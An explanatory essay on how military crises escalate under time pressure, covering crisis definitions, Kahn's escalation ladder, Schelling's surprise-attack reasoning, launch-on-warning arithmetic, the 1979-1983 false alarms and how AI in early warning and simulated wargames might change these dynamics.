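# How military crises escalate under time pressure, and what AI changes

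## What a crisis is and how it escalates

A military crisis is a situation in which a government's leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Strategists and political scientists developed most of the terms for describing crises and escalation during the Cold War, with nuclear war in mind. These terms now also have to cover armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI).

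In an invented example, two neighbouring countries, Blue and Red, are on bad terms. Late one night, a Blue coastal radar picks up a contact that could be a strayed airliner, a drone or an attack aircraft, and that will reach the coast in about ten minutes. The duty commander cannot tell which it is and puts fighters and missile crews on alert, which seems low-risk and prudent. Red detects the alert but not the radar contact that prompted it. Red's generals see a neighbour readying its forces at night for no apparent reason, so they ready their own missile batteries. Blue's commander now faces a possible intruder and a hostile mobilisation, and treats each as evidence about the other, and a Blue crew fires two minutes before the contact would reach the coast.

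Nobody here wanted a war or acted foolishly given what they knew. But the decision time (the time between learning of an event and the last moment a response would still be useful) ran out before anyone could identify the contact.

### What counts as a crisis

Much of the later work starts from the definition in Charles Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969). Hermann counted a situation as a crisis when it threatens high-priority goals of the people deciding, leaves them little time to respond before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Leaders must perceive all three conditions, because they act on the situation they think they are in. The definition was based on the hypothesis that people decide differently when threat, short time and surprise come together than when only one or two of them are present.

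Hermann judged whether time was "short" by how soon the choice itself would change, not by a fixed number of hours. President Kennedy's advisers had about a week to decide how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Hermann still called that short, because the missiles would have been far harder to remove once they were ready to fire.

Hermann's definition of a crisis originally required surprise. He placed situations in a cube whose axes were threat, time and awareness, and classed a grave, urgent situation that leaders had expected as "reflexive" rather than as a crisis. He reasoned that leaders who have seen trouble coming probably have a plan and will apply it with small changes, faster than they would decide in a crisis and with less attention to alternatives. On this view, the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 was not a crisis for Washington, because American officials had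 anticipated it. That is an awkward result, and Hermann later dropped surprise as a necessary condition.

Michael Brecher's revised definition also drops surprise as a condition. The version that Brecher and Wilkenfeld (1982) applied to 185 cases from 1945 to 1962 in *Crises in World Politics* requires leaders to perceive a threat, a finite time for response and a likelihood of military hostilities. It includes the Berlin blockade, which an earlier definition excluded. It also includes crises during wars, such as the one Britain faced after the defeat of France in 1940. A definition based only on the chance of war breaking out would exclude these. Brecher's version excludes disputes with no prospect of fighting, however grave or sudden they are.

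Defining a crisis by finite time rather than short time includes cases like the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in 1958, which gave the Western powers six months and which Hermann had excluded. Such an ultimatum sets a deadline, a known moment after which an outcome is fixed. A deadline can change what leaders want to do while leaving them plenty of time to think. Grouping these cases with ten-minute radar alarms makes it hard to tell how haste itself affects a decision.

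### Thresholds and the ladder

Blue's commander thought of the alert as a precaution, but it became escalation because Red's generals took it for something more. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines escalation subjectively, as a conflict's intensity or scope crossing a threshold that one or more of the participants consider significant.

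Some thresholds are obvious to nearly everyone, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Others exist for only one side. In 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders read the choice as a major escalation. Violence can also grow enormously without crossing any threshold that people notice at the time. American submarines went from sinking very little Japanese shipping to destroying Japan's economy, and no single action along the way changed the terms of the war. Planners cannot list all of the other side's thresholds in advance, because some do not exist until the event. RAND gives the example of American analysts, who cannot say with certainty how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of its satellites. The government's leaders may not know either.

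Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, made the best-known attempt to rank the stages of escalation. The ladder in his book *On Escalation* (1965) has 44 rungs and six thresholds. It begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously (review in The Harvard Crimson, 1965), and ends with "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn meant the ladder as a device for generating scenarios, and its order is easy to dispute. In the transcription on the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* page, which wargamers use, "harassing acts of violence" are on rung 8 and "super-ready status" is on rung 11, but a country that has just lost an aircraft and its crew may consider that loss worse than an alert.

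Kahn derived the idea of escalation dominance from the ladder. *Dancing with the Bear* (Morgan, 2012) quotes a definition of it as a capacity that gives its holder "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". Suppose Blue can close Red's ports and Red has no comparable reply. Red must then accept the closure or cross some quite different threshold, at greater risk to itself. If Red's leaders foresee this choice, Blue may only need to threaten the closure.

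The argument holds only if Red's leaders recognise their disadvantage, mind the harm they would suffer more than losing the dispute, and have no other way of hurting Blue. RAND found that these conditions seldom hold against a committed opponent, even when one side is vastly stronger. Attempts to impose dominance more often led the opponent to escalate in turn or prolong the conflict. Dominance is easiest to achieve against a weak state without nuclear weapons, where there is also the least reason to fear uncontrolled escalation.

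The ladder has drawn heavier criticism. Morgan objects that a planner who takes it literally assumes that both sides see the same rungs, agree on where they stand and control their forces well enough to move up or down at will. RAND adds that climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas states can escalate by mistake and usually find it harder to de-escalate. Its researchers prefer the image of people crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. Kahn saw many of these problems himself. He devoted a chapter to the ladder's defects, and in passages collected by the Hudson Institute he warned that nations can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it, and that one side can start a quarrel but it usually takes two to end it. Prospect magazine reported that strategists have nonetheless returned to his ladder in response to the war in Ukraine. Shared names for limits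 are probably useful even when the order of the rungs is doubtful.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly cross a threshold, either to gain an advantage (as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War) or to signal that worse will follow. It is inadvertent when leaders act deliberately but do not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Blue's alert was an example, and RAND interprets the advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war, as another. Escalation is accidental when it results from something the responsible leaders did not intend, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised strike. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The British raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision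 to begin the Blitz.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A threat may stop a leader who is weighing a deliberate step, but a leader who does not know there is a step to weigh needs information instead. Threats do nothing about a faulty launcher or a crew that has misread its orders, which call for engineering, training and clear instructions. The remedies can also conflict. Measures to deter an attack may make accidents more likely, and restraint meant to prevent misunderstanding may encourage an opponent who was already thinking of pushing harder.

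One case does not fit this scheme well. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against a North Vietnamese attack that never took place, and the United States responded with air strikes. RAND lists the episode among the accidents in a footnote, but says in the main text only that a deliberate response to a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. By the definitions above the strikes were deliberate, because President Johnson's government intended them and could hardly have thought them trivial. Yet North Vietnam could not have deterred them with any threat, since they were a response to something it had not done, and no safety device on an American aircraft would have prevented them. Classifying the strikes as deliberate or accidental does not by itself identify the remedy, which was a better check on the false report.

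An essay from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that history offers few examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This limits what the radar example can show, because it stops at a single shot and people in both capitals would still have to choose to go on. But leaders can authorise every step towards a war, as Johnson authorised his strikes, and still have misunderstood what the earlier steps meant to the other side.

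### Why firmness helps in one crisis and harms in another

After the shot, Red's leaders have to decide whether to stand their batteries down or bring up more. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes two models that imply opposite choices. According to a course note on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models trace wars to misperception. A state adopts a policy expecting it to make the other side comply, but the policy makes matters worse.

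In the spiral model, each state exaggerates the other's hostility. The two could bridge their differences, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with threats, which the other takes as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing the defenders are to fight, and concessions reinforce that mistake. Jervis returned to both models in *War and Misperception* (1988). A summary of that article on adambrown.info labels the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, the wars they seem to fit.

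Suppose Red stands down. If Blue went on alert out of fear, Red has removed the best evidence that an attack was coming, and Blue's commander can relax. If Blue was probing for weakness, Red has shown that probing works, and the next probe will go further. If Red brings up more batteries instead, a frightened Blue sees its fear confirmed and moves even closer to firing, while a probing Blue learns that Red will fight and has a reason to stop. Red's choice therefore depends on Blue's motive, but Red can learn very little about it from the alert, because Blue would have ordered the alert in either case.

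According to the MIT note, sometimes either carrots or sticks will work, and sometimes neither will. Leaders can also combine them, as RAND recommends for limited conflicts with regional nuclear powers. Threats against crossing a threshold work better when the opponent can be reasonably confident that its restraint will be met with restraint. For Red, that would mean keeping its existing batteries manned, moving no new ones forward and saying so. This hedges against misdiagnosing the opponent, though a badly frightened one may still notice only the batteries.

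It is unclear how many wars start this way. Jervis thought there were too many kinds of misperception and of war to draw a definitive conclusion about how misperception affects war. He also pointed out that states can go to war while seeing each other accurately. For that reason, another course note on MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats spirals that stem from competition for security separately. Scholars also prefer to study wars, so they know little about how often leaders misread each other in peacetime without consequence. Without that comparison, analysts can use the two models to decide what to look for in a crisis, but not to estimate the odds of war.

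### Three military uses of AI

AI could enter the radar example at different points. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions while a person decides. In this example, it might label the contact a probable attack aircraft or advise the commander to order the alert. The danger, as in the Gulf of Tonkin, is that a person acts deliberately on a bad report. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring such uses, from finding patterns in intelligence to planning for contingencies.

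With autonomous action, the software itself carries out the act. A missile battery might classify the contact and fire under rules that people set months earlier. If it misclassifies an airliner, the escalation is accidental, and people have less opportunity to step in. If it follows its rules, but Red interprets its action as an attack when Blue's leaders had thought such an action harmless when approving the rules, the escalation is inadvertent, and better engineering would not have prevented it.

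Researchers also have AI models play the leaders in simulated crises. The results are evidence about how a model chooses when it is in charge. They do not automatically apply to the other two uses, because an officer might ignore the same model's advice and a missile battery may run a different kind of software. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 such games with three large language models (programs that learn from text and produce it): GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers and chose their moves from a 30-option adaptation of Kahn's ladder, which they saw as verbal descriptions without rung numbers. Each turn they announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match it. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised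 act. Only the side that had suffered the accident was informed. The opponent saw the move and had to guess the intent, as Red's generals did with the alert.

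## Why a short warning makes acting first look safer

In the radar example, Blue had almost no time left and fired because waiting seemed more dangerous than acting. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, analysed this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

### Schelling's burglar

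Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, which gives each a reason to shoot first. Schelling asked whether this mutual suspicion could lead two people to shoot even if both reason correctly.

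At first he found that the two sides' fears mostly did not feed on each other. He gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, then worked out the other's best response. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. Once one side's chance passes 50%, the other does better by attacking, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too, which makes war certain. Below that threshold, mutual fear adds nothing to the danger.

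Nervousness could explain why people seem to feel a crisis build gradually. A householder facing a burglar becomes slightly more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened. The burglar notices, and each makes the other more nervous. Schelling compared this nervousness to the errors of warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. For a given budget, officers can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If Red seems more dangerous, Blue will act on weaker evidence. That makes Blue more likely to attack by mistake, which gives Red a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Each change makes sense for the side making it, but together they leave both sides worse off. Under some assumptions, two equally trustworthy opponents would do better without warning systems.

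### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. It saves the missiles from destruction on the ground, but the decision to fire must rest on sensor evidence alone. American planners adopted a version called "launch under attack" in the late 1970s. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair thinks this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really under way.

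A land-based Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could need less (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Officers must use part of that time to check the alarm, reach the president and send out any order, so fifteen minutes is a generous round figure for the president's decision. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven minutes in an account reprinted by the National Security Archive. When his military assistant, William Odom, took a call in October 1979 about a missile supposedly launched off Oregon, he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

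### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a leader could reason from a false alarm to a launch without any obvious blunder. Suppose that acting now costs F = 60, whether or not the attack is real. Waiting costs S = 100 if the attack is real and nothing if it is not. If p is the probability of an attack, waiting costs 100p on average, so acting is cheaper when

p > F/S = 60/100 = 0.6.

Schelling's more general rule gives the same answer. A player should attack when the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Here those losses are 60 and 40, so the threshold is odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%.

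Now suppose a sensor detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods. The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand (the prior chance). If the prior chance is 0.1% in normal times, then 100 out of 100,000 such periods contain an attack, and the sensor detects 95 of them. The other 99,900 periods produce 999 false alarms. Even with a sensor this accurate, only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%, so waiting is much the better choice.

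Suppose a crisis has raised the prior chance of attack to 10%. Out of 100,000 periods, 10,000 now contain attacks, which produce 9,500 alarms, and 90,000 are quiet, which produce 900. The same alarm from the same sensor now means a 91% chance of attack, and acting looks much safer than waiting. A prior chance of only 1.6% would be enough for a single alarm to raise the probability of attack past the threshold.

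A second, independent sensor of the same quality can reverse the choice. It would miss 475 of the 9,500 real attacks and stay silent in 891 of the 900 false alarms. If it is silent, the chance of attack falls from 91% to 35%. If the leader has a few minutes to wait for that reading, waiting could prevent a war.

Leaders can also reduce the danger of waiting in advance. A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, so it loses less by waiting. If survivable forces cut S to 65, the threshold rises to 60/65, or 0.92, and waiting is better at 91% even before the second reading. The margin is thin, with an expected loss of 59 from waiting against 60 from acting first, and a prior chance above about 11% would reverse the result. But survivable forces still shift the balance toward waiting, which is the reasoning behind submarines and mobile launchers.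 They contribute to crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears an attack.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. After months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

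After a false warning of nuclear attack, NORAD sent up ten fighters. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The same report says satellites had failed to confirm the attack six minutes after the warning. Radars detected nothing either. Wright (2015) adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical from the start.

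This matches the quiet-period case in the model, where the prior chance of attack is low and the second sensor detects nothing. The prior is hard to pin down, though, because relations had already worsened over the previous year, according to the National Security Archive. Experience may be a better reason for scepticism. Besides 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 at which officers assessed a possible threat to North America, and none of those threats turned out to be an attack.

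The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly putting 2s into messages that should have contained zeros. Command posts saw different numbers, which followed no pattern resembling an attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) that the sensors' own readings on the same boards were blank, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The fault recurred on 6 June.

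Bomber crews nevertheless started their engines both times. A model can explain this only if it includes options besides "launch" and "wait" and lets the harm from acting depend on the action. If, again with invented numbers, starting the engines does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 units in a real attack, the threshold is 5%, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real is reason enough to start them. Brown similarly described the practice as a precaution that Strategic Air Command took even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

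A precaution carries little risk only if the other side does not see it and respond, which was the problem with Blue's alert. The National Security Archive records that reporters asked whether Soviet officers could detect an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

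How close the United States came to a launch is still in dispute. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had assessed the data correctly and many steps remained before any launch. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings against critics who say American missiles are on a hair trigger. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, told a committee in 1985 that several false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

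According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have reacted more strongly if relations had been tense or if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The worked example supports him. In it, a silent second sensor is enough to stop a launch when leaders put the prior chance of an attack at 10%, but not when they put it above about 24%. The safeguards worked in 1980, but they might have failed during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

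### Petrov and the five missiles

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came at a tenser time. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review, completed in 1990, which found that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger" in 1983. A Soviet officer therefore had some reason to think an attack more likely, even before any warning, than his American counterparts had in 1979.

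Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) explains that Petrov doubted the report because the United States seemed unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because the system was new and had not been tested much. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

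Petrov's doubt about the system corresponds to a higher false alarm rate in the model. If a new sensor gives false alarms in 10% of quiet periods instead of 1%, the chance that an alarm in a crisis signals a real attack falls from 91% to 51%, and waiting becomes the better choice. His point about the five missiles worked like a second reading, because a real attack would probably not have produced that evidence. He needed some knowledge of American strategy and Soviet engineering to make these judgements. His superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol, but a rule to report whatever the screen showed would have prevented him from acting on either judgement.

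Petrov was deciding what to tell his superiors, though the case is often told as if he could have launched a strike himself. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that war could easily have followed if he had trusted the machine. That is possible, but his superiors would still have had to make their own decision, and nobody can know what they would have done with a report of five missiles.

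### What the model leaves out

The second sensor is valuable only if its errors are independent of the first one's. In November 1979 several command centres showed the same attack, which looked like confirmation, but the data came from a single source. With the invented numbers, an officer in normal times who mistook two such screens for independent alarms would put the chance of attack at 90%, when the correct figure was still 9%. American designers guarded against this by requiring the sensors to detect different physical things, so satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars detected the missile itself. A fault in one is unlikely to produce the same error in the other, though both sets of data still passed through shared computers.

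Waiting may also become riskier with each minute. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. A president who waits for a second reading may therefore be unable to receive it, or to give any orders afterwards. Missiles that can survive an attack do not solve this by themselves, because someone must still be able to order their launch. Fear of losing command also led the Soviet Union to build its semi-automatic Perimeter system.

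F is probably the least realistic number. The example sets the loss from acting at 60 whether or not the attack is real, but launching at a country that has not attacked would start the war the leader feared, against an opponent with all its forces intact. If that mistake is as bad as being attacked, or worse, the threshold for acting rises steeply. Holding back after an alarm then takes no special courage, and the case for launch on warning depends on how much a launch would save if the attack were real.

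### Second-strike confidence and risky uses of AI

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. In the example, this confidence lowers S, so the few seconds saved by automation matter less relative to the risk of machine error. A state that expects to lose everything in an enemy's first strike may accept an unreliable system because it is fast.

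Horowitz thinks differences in second-strike confidence may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and why North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles is harder to explain this way. Horowitz attributes it to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is a plausible cause, but a different one from doubt about a second strike. He also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own officers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their choices alone could not show which explanation is right. Horowitz calls the link between second-strike confidence and automation an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer.

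AI could also weaken the confidence his argument depends on. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers continuously while software combined their reports with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing missile submarines. A government that thought its opponent could find its launchers and submarines would have more reason to fire their missiles before losing them.

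There are fairly strong technical reasons to doubt that AI would let an attacker find and destroy all of a country's mobile missile launchers and submarines. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Small underwater vehicles that could follow submarines have little power and poor communications, and watching the passages submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz doubts that AI alone could overcome these obstacles, though faster progress in AI and related technologies would increase the danger.

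These difficulties may discourage a would-be attacker more than they reassure its opponents. An attacker needs to find nearly all of the defender's force, while the defender may worry about losing a good part of it. The defender also cannot inspect the attacker's software to see how well it works. Leaders act on their own estimate of S. If fear of AI surveillance raises that estimate, Horowitz's argument implies that they will accept more risk in their own use of AI, even if the surveillance would have failed.

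### Would AI early warning buy time?

The United States is still at an early stage of using AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that such work is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But work on missile warning continues. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a Pentagon project to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources, and software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reject false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude.

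Horowitz and Messmer both think AI could allow more time for decisions, because software may recognise a launch faster than people can. Faster detection would probably add little time, since satellites already detect launches soon after they happen and AI cannot slow the missile down. There is more time to save in checking whether an alarm is real. During a false alarm in June 1980, bomber crews had their orders in less than two minutes, but the conference to assess the threat ended 32 minutes after the first false display. A real land-based missile would have landed by then. Duty officers had concluded much earlier that the data were wrong, but it took longer to find the source of the error and settle the matter.

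AI might shorten this stage. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and to spot sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Some of these problems can be fixed without AI. After June 1980, NORAD added a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what they were sending to the other command posts.

Better warning can also make the remaining errors more dangerous. Suppose AI cuts the first sensor's false alarms from 1% of quiet periods to 0.1%, with everything else in the example unchanged. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but an alarm in a crisis now means a 99% chance of attack. If the second sensor stays silent, that chance falls only to 84%, still well above the 60% threshold, so officers who would have stood down under the old system would now recommend a launch. But if the first sensor's false-alarm rate in a crisis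 is actually still 1%, the correct figure is 35%, and they would be launching at an opponent who had probably not attacked.

It would be hard to find out which rate is right. There are no records of large nuclear attacks, so developers have to train the software on simulated ones. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises either. A false alarm rate measured in peacetime would not show how the system behaves when an opponent disperses its forces, jams sensors or feeds them false signals. Automation bias (relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants) would add to the problem. A government that trusted the software might also employ fewer people in Petrov's position.

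Horowitz expects early enthusiasm to make people trust the technology too much, accidents to make them trust it too little, and experience to eventually bring their trust closer to what its performance warrants. Distrust can also be dangerous, because officers might ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. But he suggests that a little too much doubt about missile warnings could be a useful hedge.

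The example suggests that AI would help more in the second sensor than in the first. If the second sensor detected 99% of attacks instead of 95%, its silence would lower the 84% to 52%, and waiting would again be the better choice. This holds only if the two systems do not share software or training data that could make them fail together. Schelling also warned that better warning systems do not always increase stability, because some improvements lead each side to accept a higher risk of a false alarm than before.

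## What time pressure does to judgement

The launch-on-warning example was based on the assumption that time pressure limits a leader's evidence but doesn't impair their reasoning. Psychologists have tested that assumption in the laboratory, and political scientists have looked for signs of haste in what leaders wrote during real crises.

### Measuring the shortage

Time pressure occurs when doing a task properly takes more time than is available, and its severity is the ratio of the time needed to the time available. Suppose Blue's commander needs three minutes to check the radar contact against flight plans, four to question civilian air traffic control and seven to get a fighter close enough to look. Done one after another, these checks take 14 minutes, but the contact arrives in ten, so the ratio is 1.4. If three officers start all the checks at once, they finish in seven minutes, which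 removes the time pressure even though the aircraft is flying just as fast.

Time pressure therefore depends on how long a decision takes as well as how fast events move. A crew with a well-practised drill may have time to spare in a two-minute emergency, while a cabinet that has to agree a position with its allies may be short of time over two weeks. R also depends on how sure the leader wants to be, so R is hard to observe in a real crisis. In the laboratory, researchers can measure how long people take without a time limit and then give others less time.

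A deadline like the one in the Berlin ultimatum can matter even without such a shortfall. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) had pairs of people bargain over a prize and found that many agreements came in the last seconds before the deadline. The bargainers could have settled earlier, but conceding early means giving something up. A government that holds out until an ultimatum has nearly expired may be doing so for the same reason.

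Stress can also impair judgement when there is no time limit. Giora Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, gave 101 students multiple-choice problems with no time limit and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they looked through them less systematically. So an officer who decides too early that a contact is hostile may be short of time or frightened, and extra time would help less if the cause is fear.

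### From a short clock to a worse choice

In the usual account, haste damages a decision in several ways. Blue's commander considers firing and holding fire, but not telephoning Red. He makes one check instead of three. He settles on an interpretation after the first piece of evidence by matching the contact to something familiar, perhaps the attack he has trained for, and spends the remaining minutes preparing to act on it. These effects reinforce each other. A commander comparing two options looks for less information than one comparing five, and with little information coming in, he is less likely to give up a familiar interpretation.

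There is good evidence that people under time pressure look at less information. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose among gambles. Participants had to open boxes on a screen to see the payoffs and probabilities, and a computer recorded which boxes they opened. With 25 seconds per choice, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they were more selective still, and they moved from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on a single feature. This may have been the right thing to do, because in the researchers' computer simulations a shortcut of that kind often did better than trying to weigh every option fully and running out of time halfway.

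In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Choice Behavior* (1981), Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles. Those with the least time paid more attention to possible losses and made safer choices. This finding is hard to apply to a missile alarm, where the leader may not know which choice is safer. A president who thinks mainly about what he could lose might hold back for fear of starting a war, or might launch for fear that his missiles will be destroyed if he waits.

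Some evidence also suggests that people under time pressure commit early to a judgement. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund (1983), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences*, asked students to judge a job candidate from favourable and unfavourable information, and varied which came first. Whatever came first had more influence when students were short of time, and less when they expected to have to justify their judgement. If radar crews behave similarly, their judgement of an aircraft depends a good deal on whether the first person to speak calls it an airliner or a bomber.

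### When hurrying does little harm

Two experiments with hospital doctors suggest that time pressure can make judgement much less accurate, but that this effect easily disappears. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues had 42 trainee physicians diagnose written cases and led some of them to think they were falling behind schedule. These doctors spent 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 for the others. Their average accuracy score was 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the others, which amounts to 37% more errors.

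In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some trainees to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes and others to be careful and thorough. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and the careful group 89, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 44.5% and 45%. One explanation is that the quick group could still take as much time as it needed, so it was hurrying without being under time pressure in the sense used here. But the studies used different cases and the study that found harm was small, so the contrast is only suggestive.

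Time pressure does not seem to make people generally reckless. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann found that it had no effect on how much risk people took when they could only gain, and made them more cautious when they could only lose. Stress may have the opposite effect. In *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined the results of 26 experiments and found that stressed people made slightly riskier and worse choices, by about 0.17 standard deviations. A crisis usually brings both time pressure and stress, and these results do not show which effect would be stronger.

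Experiments on time pressure can mislead when they exclude people who miss the deadline. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to a common fund than people who had to wait. Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories, and their *Registered Replication Report* (2017) found almost no effect. Across all participants, those under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. The hurried group gave about ten points more only when the researchers left out people who had missed their time limit. Nearly two-thirds of the hurried group had missed it, and those who answered in time were probably more generous to begin with. Historians face the same difficulty, since leaders who decide quickly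 may differ from slower ones in many other ways.

These mixed experimental results suggest that the benefit of extra time depends on what the person still has left to do with it. This matters for theories that treat haste as a steady source of error. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint, sets out a formal model in which stress, bias and sensitivity to loss distort judgement, and more time to decide reduces the distortion. That is reasonable as a general tendency.

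### What leaders wrote before wars

No one can randomly assign governments to short and long crises, so the historical studies use documents. In *The 1914 Case*, Ole Holsti (1965) studied messages that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War, using content analysis (counting themes in texts by fixed rules). As the crisis deepened, the leaders referred to time pressure more often. They also tended to describe their own side as having few or no alternatives, while they thought their enemies still had a choice.

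That asymmetry is dangerous if the leaders believed what they said. A government that thinks only the other side can still stop the crisis will wait for the other side to do so. But diplomats write to persuade, and "we have no choice" is also useful to tell an ally who wants restraint or a public that will later assign blame. The leaders may also have mentioned time simply because it was running out. Holsti's counts of what leaders said about their situation cannot establish that they would have chosen differently with another week.

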